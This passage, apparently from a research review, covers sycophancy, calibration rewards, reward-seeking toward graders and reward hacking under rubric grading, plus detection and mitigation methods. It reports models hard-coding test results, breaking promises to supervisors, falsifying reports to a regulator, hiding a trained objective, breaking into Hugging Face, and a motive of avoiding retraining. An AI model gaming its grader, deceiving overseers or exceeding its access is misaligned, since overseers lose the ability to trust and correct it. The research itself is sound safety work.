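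The evidence from Claude 2's actual training is less clear. The model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning progressed, but it was already sycophantic when this stage began. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a penalty on agreement that would stop such an increase while changing the trained policy as little as possible.

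#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the causes in more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

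Adding a new reward can make training encourage flattery even if the old reward still discourages it. Suppose flattering answers score 0.3 points lower than others on the main signal and 0.5 points higher on users' ratings. With the main signal alone, training discourages flattery. If the main signal counts for 60% of the reward and users' ratings for 40%, flattering answers score 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02 points higher than others, and training begins to encourage them.

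Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and none of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It described its explanation of the causes as an early assessment and published no experiments that removed the changes one at a time, so the relative importance of the thumbs-up reward is unknown.

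#### Do users want agreement?

The users who liked the update may have been right about what they enjoyed. Wu and colleagues summarise three experiments, with 2,405 participants, that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. People who received validating advice about their conflicts rated the assistant higher and trusted it more. They also became more convinced that they were right, and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. This is causal evidence that an answer can please its reader and still leave them worse off, at least in how they handle a dispute.

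Agreement is often the right response, but older measurements tended not to account for this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences and took into account whether each user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

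| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters for HH-RLHF, the collection that Sharma and colleagues used, favoured agreement much more when the user was right about the facts than when the user was wrong about a moral question. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who judged answers to their own messages, did the opposite. This undermines the simple explanation that human raters generally reward flattery. However, a reward model could still learn to favour agreement from cases where it was appropriate and apply that preference where it is not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these data to test this.

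They tested whether an automated judge's instructions could cause sycophancy. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because judges that applied them tended to favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one 3-billion-parameter model with a judge told to prioritise it and another with a judge told to prioritise its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group of models failed to challenge claims that needed correcting in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the second group. The gap was 0.3 percentage points at step 10. By step 1,000, the model from the first group failed more often in all 20 pairs. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

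The effect is causal but small, and the researchers picked the values to make it visible. Model judges may still be more likely than people to encourage flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that model judges chose the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Not all sycophancy comes from graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.2% to 47.9%, and that adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points without further training. Training a model to sound warmer can also affect what it says. Wu and colleagues describe a *Nature* study in which Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five models this way. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they affirmed false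 beliefs more often, especially when users said they were sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

### Confidence

A model can sound certain and still give in to its user. When Sharma and colleagues asked assistants whether they were sure of their answers, some abandoned correct answers even after stating high confidence in them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers therefore can't assume that making a model less deferential will also make its confidence more accurate.

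A common explanation for models' overconfidence is that graders prefer it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so training teaches models to assert things whether they know them or not. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but the experiments described earlier support its claim about raters, since judges rated hedged answers lower than confident ones with the same content. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) cites evidence of the overconfidence itself. Models tend to overstate their confidence when asked how confident they are, and reasoning models often give a definite answer even when their own reasoning expresses doubt.

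Neither finding shows that the graders' preference caused the overconfidence. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) notes that the effect of preference training on confidence depends on the data and the objective. In experiments by Lamparth and colleagues, stated confidence did not change under ordinary training with a reward model and rose only when they penalised length.

Some preference for confidence is also reasonable. Someone who asks for a train time wants the time, and a warning on every answer doesn't help them spot the wrong ones. A grader who dislikes needless hedges and one who dislikes all hedges will give similar scores when most answers are right. Their scores differ on questions the model can't answer, where a hedge is most useful.

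Several teams have tried to reward accurate confidence directly. The model states a probability c that its answer is right, and the Brier score charges it

(c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average charge is lowest when c equals p, so overstating confidence costs the model reward.

A reward based only on this penalty can favor giving up over guessing. If a model has an even chance of being right and honestly states 50% confidence, its penalty is 0.25, while a deliberate non-answer with a stated confidence of 0 has no penalty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar strategy in a 3-billion-parameter model trained with one Brier-based reward. The model answered questions when it was moderately confident but gave up on others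 instead of offering an educated guess. In one example, it gave up in six of its eight attempts.

Adding one point for a right answer removes this incentive. With honest confidence, the average reward becomes

p − p × (1 − p) = p²

which is never less than the zero it would get for giving up. The model then has a reason to guess even when it is very unsure, but also to state how unsure it is. Whether that is better than "I don't know" depends on whether the user sees the stated confidence and takes it into account.

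## When the model learns to anticipate its grader

A policy can pick up the habits described so far without any concept of a grader. Training might also teach it the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. They define it as a model representing its grader and basing its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A belief here is information that the model recalls and acts on as if it were true.

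A grader's errors can affect much more of a model's behavior if the model seeks reward than if it has only learned habits. A model with a habit of writing long answers keeps writing them, but a reward-seeking model could switch on its first attempt if it predicted that its next grader would prefer short ones, much as exam candidates adapt their answers to the marking criteria. It could also exploit a weakness in the grader that no training run had rewarded or, if its predictions are wrong, try to exploit one that the grader doesn't have.

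Reward-seeking is not the same as reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination.

| | Reasons about what will score well | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits the grader | Hard-codes the results that the tests expect, having concluded that this will score higher | A game-playing program spins its boat in circles because this earned it points |
| Behaves as intended | Considers hard-coding the results, but decides that a grader would probably notice | Solves the task without thinking about reward |

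The two kinds of model in the bottom row can produce identical programs. Their behavior differs only when the first kind predicts that it won't be graded or that it can fool the grader.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Some models write about graders in their reasoning. A version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even ones. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The researchers chose this example because it is striking. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to bring out such behaviour, and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Written reasoning can therefore miss some cases, and it often doesn't closely match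 what the model then does.

Stating a grader's preference in the prompt is not a reliable test either, because the model may not believe it, or may suspect it is being tested and choose whatever it thinks the testers hope to see. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on synthetic documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that presented a false claim about the grader as fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so that a model couldn't copy the response.

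Testing a model with a single false belief gave ambiguous results. If a model learns that graders like a certain style and starts using it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model read that European law required a certain style of code, it concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style.

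The researchers therefore set the grader against another party. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers a feature and the other party prefers its opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences exchanged. The measure is

grader gap = share of answers with the feature when the grader prefers it − share when the other party prefers it

If the first copy uses the feature in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the other party would have a negative gap.

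For most of the tests, they chose three features of Python code that have no right answer:

- building a list in one compact expression (a list comprehension) or adding the items one at a time in a loop
- putting text in double or single quotation marks
- catching errors and returning a fallback value, or letting the program stop at once

The other party was either the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The law served as a control because it has no natural place in a model's understanding of its own situation. Each copy read about 20 million tokens of documents, split equally between the two parties.

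To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly showed which party each version had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit its graders. Its average grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Redwood had also trained a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to exploit its graders, but judged that it had taken to hacking less strongly, and its gap grew far less.

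### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over the three features and 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints, though the amount varied by test. When the researchers set users, leadership and the law against each other, the gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little.

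The flat gaps show that o3 was not just becoming more deferential to every authority, but they don't rule out that later checkpoints recalled the documents better. Better recall would widen an existing preference for the grader, while a gap close to zero would stay close to zero. According to the paper, recall was low in some of the test environments.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

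| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader rather than the leadership in both conditions. The documents made it keep promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but they did not teach it to break them, since the 87% is close to its rate before it had read any documents. The early checkpoint broke far fewer promises after reading either set, probably because both sets made honesty more salient. In a second test, where the model could avoid unwelcome consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, the gap between the two conditions was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

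Ordinary correction is less dependable when a model learns to anticipate its grader. If a developer penalises the model for breaking promises, it may come to value honesty, or it may learn only that this grader checks promises. Either way, it would pass the same test. Developers usually correct a bad shortcut by adding training cases in which the shortcut fails, but a model that predicts its grader correctly scores well on those cases too.

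### Exploiting biases it had only read about

The o3 experiments contrasted one pair of preferences at a time. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a model 52 false claims about how reward models score responses, according to *Diff Mining* (2026). One was that reward models score recipes higher if they include chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate, and another was that they penalise a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin. The researchers also trained the model to exploit such biases and to hide that it was doing so.

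The model went on to exploit biases that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. Habit can't easily explain this. When Yue and Vance's policies extended their refusals from a dozen former capitals to hundreds, the new questions resembled the old ones, but a recipe has little in common with a Kotlin program except that a reward model might score both. To extend this behavior from one to the other, the model had to combine what it had read about reward models with a general tendency to produce what they score highly.

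Marks and colleagues built this tendency into the model on purpose, so their result shows what such a model would do, not how often ordinary training produces one. They wanted to test auditors, and four teams of researchers investigated the model to find its hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt it and released the new version for others to practise on. *Diff Mining* looked for the objective in the differences between models' next-token predictions. The words that stood out included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", as well as "AI", which pointed to the theme the separate biases shared.

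The experiment also suggests that a model could form beliefs about graders without feedback from one. Researchers publish detailed accounts of automated judges' biases, and developers train models on text from the internet, so a reward-seeking model could take its beliefs from these accounts. None of these studies tested whether real publications have this effect.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

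Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues applied to language models, has the same purpose. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many environments.

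A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a policy can succeed in each training environment either with a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards. At the start, 99% of its successful answers come from tricks and 1% from working out what the grader rewards. If a strategy succeeds in every environment, the whole run multiplies its odds by exp(8), or about 3,000. If the run is divided equally among N environments, each trick gets its own environment's share of the training, and its odds are multiplied by exp(8/N).

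| Number of environments | Successful answers that come from working out the grader, after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 93% |

Every row has the same total amount of training. The calculation assumes that the general strategy carries over perfectly between environments and scores exactly as well as the tricks do, so the effect would be smaller in practice. *Physics of RL*, another toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training has to be for it to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

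Careful arithmetic and doing what the user asked also carry over between tasks, as reward-seeking does. Variety should favour all three over narrow tricks, so it can't alone explain why a policy would end up serving the grader instead of the user. Grading errors can explain this. A policy that serves the user and one that anticipates the grader earn the same reward when the grader approves exactly what the designers want, but the second earns more wherever the grader makes a mistake that a model can foresee. More accurate grading would therefore weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking, but would not remove reward-seeking that had already developed.

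### Evidence about released models

The o3 checkpoints come from a run without safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues suspect that standard safety training may not be enough to remove reward-seeking, but the trend they measured comes from one company's run and does not cover that stage. Their documents may also favour one party in a way they overlooked, although they matched the documents' length, tone and structure.

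One of their figures does come from a released model, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which already had a grader gap of 33 points. It sided with the grader on a harmless choice between two ways of writing a list, so this is weak evidence of what it would do if the grader rewarded dishonesty.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the work on an open model, Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. It applied the method to versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The result counts against the idea that such training always makes a model more reward-seeking. Its implications for o3 are less clear, because Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its code.

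Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. For Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation affected what the model did, at least during training. But a model can be aware of a grader without favouring it over a user, and only cases where the two conflict would show which it follows.

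Meinke, who worked on both the o3 study and the mathematical framework, goes further and thinks that models are now generally reward-seeking. Meinke cites an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that act, so the models were probably not repeating a learned habit. Meinke attributes the break-in to the pursuit of a high score. But a model that was too persistent in finishing its task might have done the same, and we can't tell from the act alone which explanation is right.

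A model's motive matters for predicting what it will do when nobody is grading it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. Either model would show a large grader gap while it expected to be graded, but the second would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect its goal.

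## Grading with rubrics

A policy that anticipates its grader gains most where the grader makes mistakes, so developers have good reason to make grading more accurate. One popular method, borrowed from schools and universities, is to replace the grader's overall impression with a rubric.

### What rubrics do for human marking

Rubrics tend to make markers more consistent. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) reports that raters who use one can reach a relatively common interpretation of students' work. An earlier review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby (2007) also found that rubrics can make marking more reliable (markers agree more often), but do not by themselves make it valid (the marks measure what they should). Validity was the problem for Elizabeth Kahn's group of teachers, whose shared rubric mostly measured whether students could write a five-paragraph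 essay. *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) notes that evidence for the benefits of rubrics has grown steadily, and so have the criticisms.

An analytic rubric gives a separate score for each criterion, while a holistic one gives one score for the whole piece of work. The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) advises that analytic rubrics are often more accurate for judging individual students, and holistic ones are easier and cheaper to use in large assessments. GRPO compares individual answers, so this advice would favour analytic rubrics for training.

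Scoring each criterion separately doesn't necessarily remove the halo effect. Sunkavalli compared automated judges with trained examiners who scored essays trait by trait, and the examiners' scores still showed the effect. But when Sunkavalli analysed the examiners alone, their halo correlations were only 0.00 to 0.26, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

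In model training, a criterion is usually a yes-or-no question with a weight. The judge answers every question, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

This gives a number between 0 and 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which are mistakes such as an answer might make, have a weight of 0.9, which the answer earns by avoiding them.

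Suppose a student asks how to test for carbon dioxide, an example question from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025). Answer A explains the limewater test in detail but wrongly adds that a gas must be carbon dioxide if it puts out a burning splint, although nitrogen does this too. Answer B says only that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky.

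| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that limewater turns milky | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that calcium carbonate forms | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says to bubble the gas through the limewater | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids presenting an unreliable test as proof | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69** | **1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66** |

Answer A scores higher despite its false claim because the two extra details are together worth slightly more than the pitfall. An empty answer would score 0.31 just for avoiding the pitfall.

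An answer key is the simplest rubric because its only criterion is that the final result must match the key. At the other extreme, developers can show the judge the whole rubric, ask for a single score from 1 to 10, and let the judge decide how much each criterion counts.

### What models gain from rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers. The researchers compared this with training on scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

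Both came from giving the judge the rubric and asking for one overall score. Adding up scores with fixed weights gave the developers more control but worse results overall, contrary to what HEQCO's advice on human marking might suggest. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, also did worse than criteria written for each question.

The HealthBench result may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test. A policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes could score higher on both. GPQA-Diamond has definite answers, so the smaller gain there is more reliable evidence that the model improved.

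Some of the benefit also comes from the reference answers. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
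| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone helped almost as much as a rubric alone, and a rubric written from a reference answer helped most.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests a similar method for training models to follow instructions. The researchers had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations. The model looked at answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored each answer on every item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a letter appeared three times, they included the program's result in the average.

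Preference training on these scores improved a 7-billion-parameter model by 4, 6 and 3 points on three benchmarks. It was the only method tested that improved the model on all five benchmarks, although one reward model did much better on AlpacaEval. The most informative comparison used the same judge with and without checklists. Training without checklists lowered the model's score on InFoBench, an instruction-following benchmark, from 78.1 to 76.1, while training with checklists and the checking programs raised it from 78.1 to 84.1.

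Even so, early versions of the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, and the overview could still satisfy the checklist. The researchers then added one requirement to every checklist, that the answer address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how such problems develop during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They had already compared both judges with a panel of three frontier models. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to accept and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

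| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The true share may be higher, because the calculation counted an acceptance as wrong only if the whole panel rejected it. Some of the rise in this share could reflect slower learning, since errors make up more of the new acceptances when there are fewer real improvements. But the policy's HealthBench score also fell after peaking at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the score rose until about step 350 and then held steady.

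A larger policy did not solve the problem. With the weak judge in medicine, the share of wrong acceptances also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

Language models sorted 53,447 wrong acceptances by cause, and three kinds of failure recurred. The examples in the table illustrate these failures with the limewater question.

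| Judge's mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an answer that meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires limewater and its change of colour, but the answer mentions only limewater |
| Treats something missing or implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | The criterion requires an explanation that calcium carbonate forms, but the answer says only that the liquid turns milky |
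| Matches the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion requires limewater, but the answer recommends "a suitable indicator" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might therefore help with either judge.

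Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that does not require a panel. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The averages are per token. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy, without seeing the rubric, becomes more likely to write the answers it would write if it saw the rubric. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end of every run, so it didn't indicate when to stop training.

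This comparison also showed that the model already had much of the necessary ability before training. With the medical rubric in its prompt, the untrained model received 0.75 from the panel, more than any trained version received without the rubric.

### When the rubric itself is incomplete

A stronger judge can apply a rubric more accurately, but it can't supply missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having frontier models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with a strong judge. The frontier models picked the answer from after training on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but picked the one from before training on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

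On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers became almost three times as long and contained more false claims.

The rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or unwanted content was absent. It is easier to list what a good medical answer should mention than every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

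These results do not prove that the imbalance caused the decline, because nobody trained a comparison model with more weight on avoiding errors. The judges without a rubric weren't neutral, since they were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several mistakes. No people compared the answers. Automated judges usually favour longer answers, though, so ordinary length bias can't explain why they preferred the shorter ones here.

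The same run looked better on HealthBench, where its scores improved. But 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards responses for what they include, so the benchmark could miss some of the same faults.

### Scoring each criterion in a separate call

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that when a judge assesses all of a rubric's criteria at once, its verdict on one criterion can change depending on which others are included, even when the answer stays the same. Using a separate call for each criterion removes this influence.

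Grading each criterion separately may do little for overall accuracy. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges grade each medical criterion in isolation, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. An average like this could hide larger shifts in individual verdicts that cancel out, which might still matter in training. Separate grading also requires many more calls. With 16 answers to a question and 18 criteria, it takes 288 calls instead of 16.

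### Planting a bias to watch it spread

A real judge has many biases at once, and researchers usually can't observe the true reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both problems with a test environment called CHERRL. They score each answer with an ordinary rubric judge and add 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. Because they record the two parts separately, they can see when the total rises but the rubric score doesn't.

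They tested four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each of two tasks, medical conversations and following instructions. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover it in time.

To explain why some features spread sooner, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps:

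odds ratio = odds of the feature in good answers / odds of the feature in other answers

A value above 1 means that the feature is more common in good answers.

| Feature and task | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Blessings, medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words, medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words, instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format, instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
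| Self-praise, medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that were already associated with good answers spread earlier, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. This resembles trait hitchhiking, except that here the grader also rewards the trait directly. Six runs are too few to establish a precise relationship, but the order in which the features spread fits this explanation fairly well.

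Once the policy had discovered a feature, how fast it spread seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce it. The fixed format spread unusually slowly. When asked to use it, the untrained model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

A bias that started late still did harm. Training without any bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A developer who saw only the total reward would have missed the drop.

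The researchers therefore built an AI agent to look for hacking in training logs. It could see the answers, the rubrics and the total score, but not the separate bonus. It compared answers from early and late in training, formed a theory about what had changed, and then searched for the step where the change began. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that checked one step at a time missed three. Each of these runs had only one planted bias, so finding several subtle biases in an ordinary run could be much harder.

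### Dropping criteria at random

If a policy finds a shortcut to meeting a criterion, a fixed rubric rewards that shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step to make the reward less predictable. It grades all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another has the same lead spread equally over four criteria. If dropout leaves out each criterion with a 50% chance, both leads average 2 points. But the single-criterion lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the spread-out lead has a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore gives a noisier signal to answers that lead on one criterion than to answers that lead on several. The researchers treat this as a motivation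 for the method, not as a proven explanation of how it works.

The trained models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions every 20 steps, but its grades did not affect training. Without dropout, the training judge's score for the largest model on the medical test climbed to 72%. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for this model.

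| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Across all the models, the largest late gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the largest model fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Peak scores with and without dropout differed much less, so a developer who could stop at the peak would gain little from dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who has no strong judge to locate the peak.

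In medicine, a dropout rate of 60% gave slightly worse results than no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated the answers did worse still, with an average of 27.0%. The policy may have been learning to exploit those criteria.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time, so a trick that exploits them usually still works. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a whole. This improved results in both fields and for every model size.

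### Adding criteria during training

Dropout can only remove existing criteria. Rezaei and colleagues add new ones as the policy changes. At each step, a language model compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version, then turns differences that the rubric does not cover into about eight new criteria per question.

In the limewater example, the original rubric gives full marks to any answer that mentions the liquid turning milky, so an answer that adds an unnecessary remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate loses no marks. Comparing it with another answer exposes the padding, and a new criterion can discourage it. One criterion that emerged during training required answers to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

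The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares its answers with another model's.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| New criteria from comparison with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| New criteria from comparison with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

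Fixed rubrics seemed to help a lot, but the whole gain disappeared after correcting for length. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics mostly reward answers for including more. New criteria raised the win rate by up to 8.6 points over fixed rubrics. After the correction, a gain of 2.4 to 3.5 points remained, so the new criteria do appear to have improved the answers.

The researchers also prove that the error in the direction of training has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding the right criteria lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that the judge applies every criterion correctly and that the new criteria matter.

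### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also search for gaps in a rubric before a policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by repeatedly attacking and repairing the rubric.

1. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is real.
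3. A third model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The judge checks that the flawed answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision has not damaged the other criteria.

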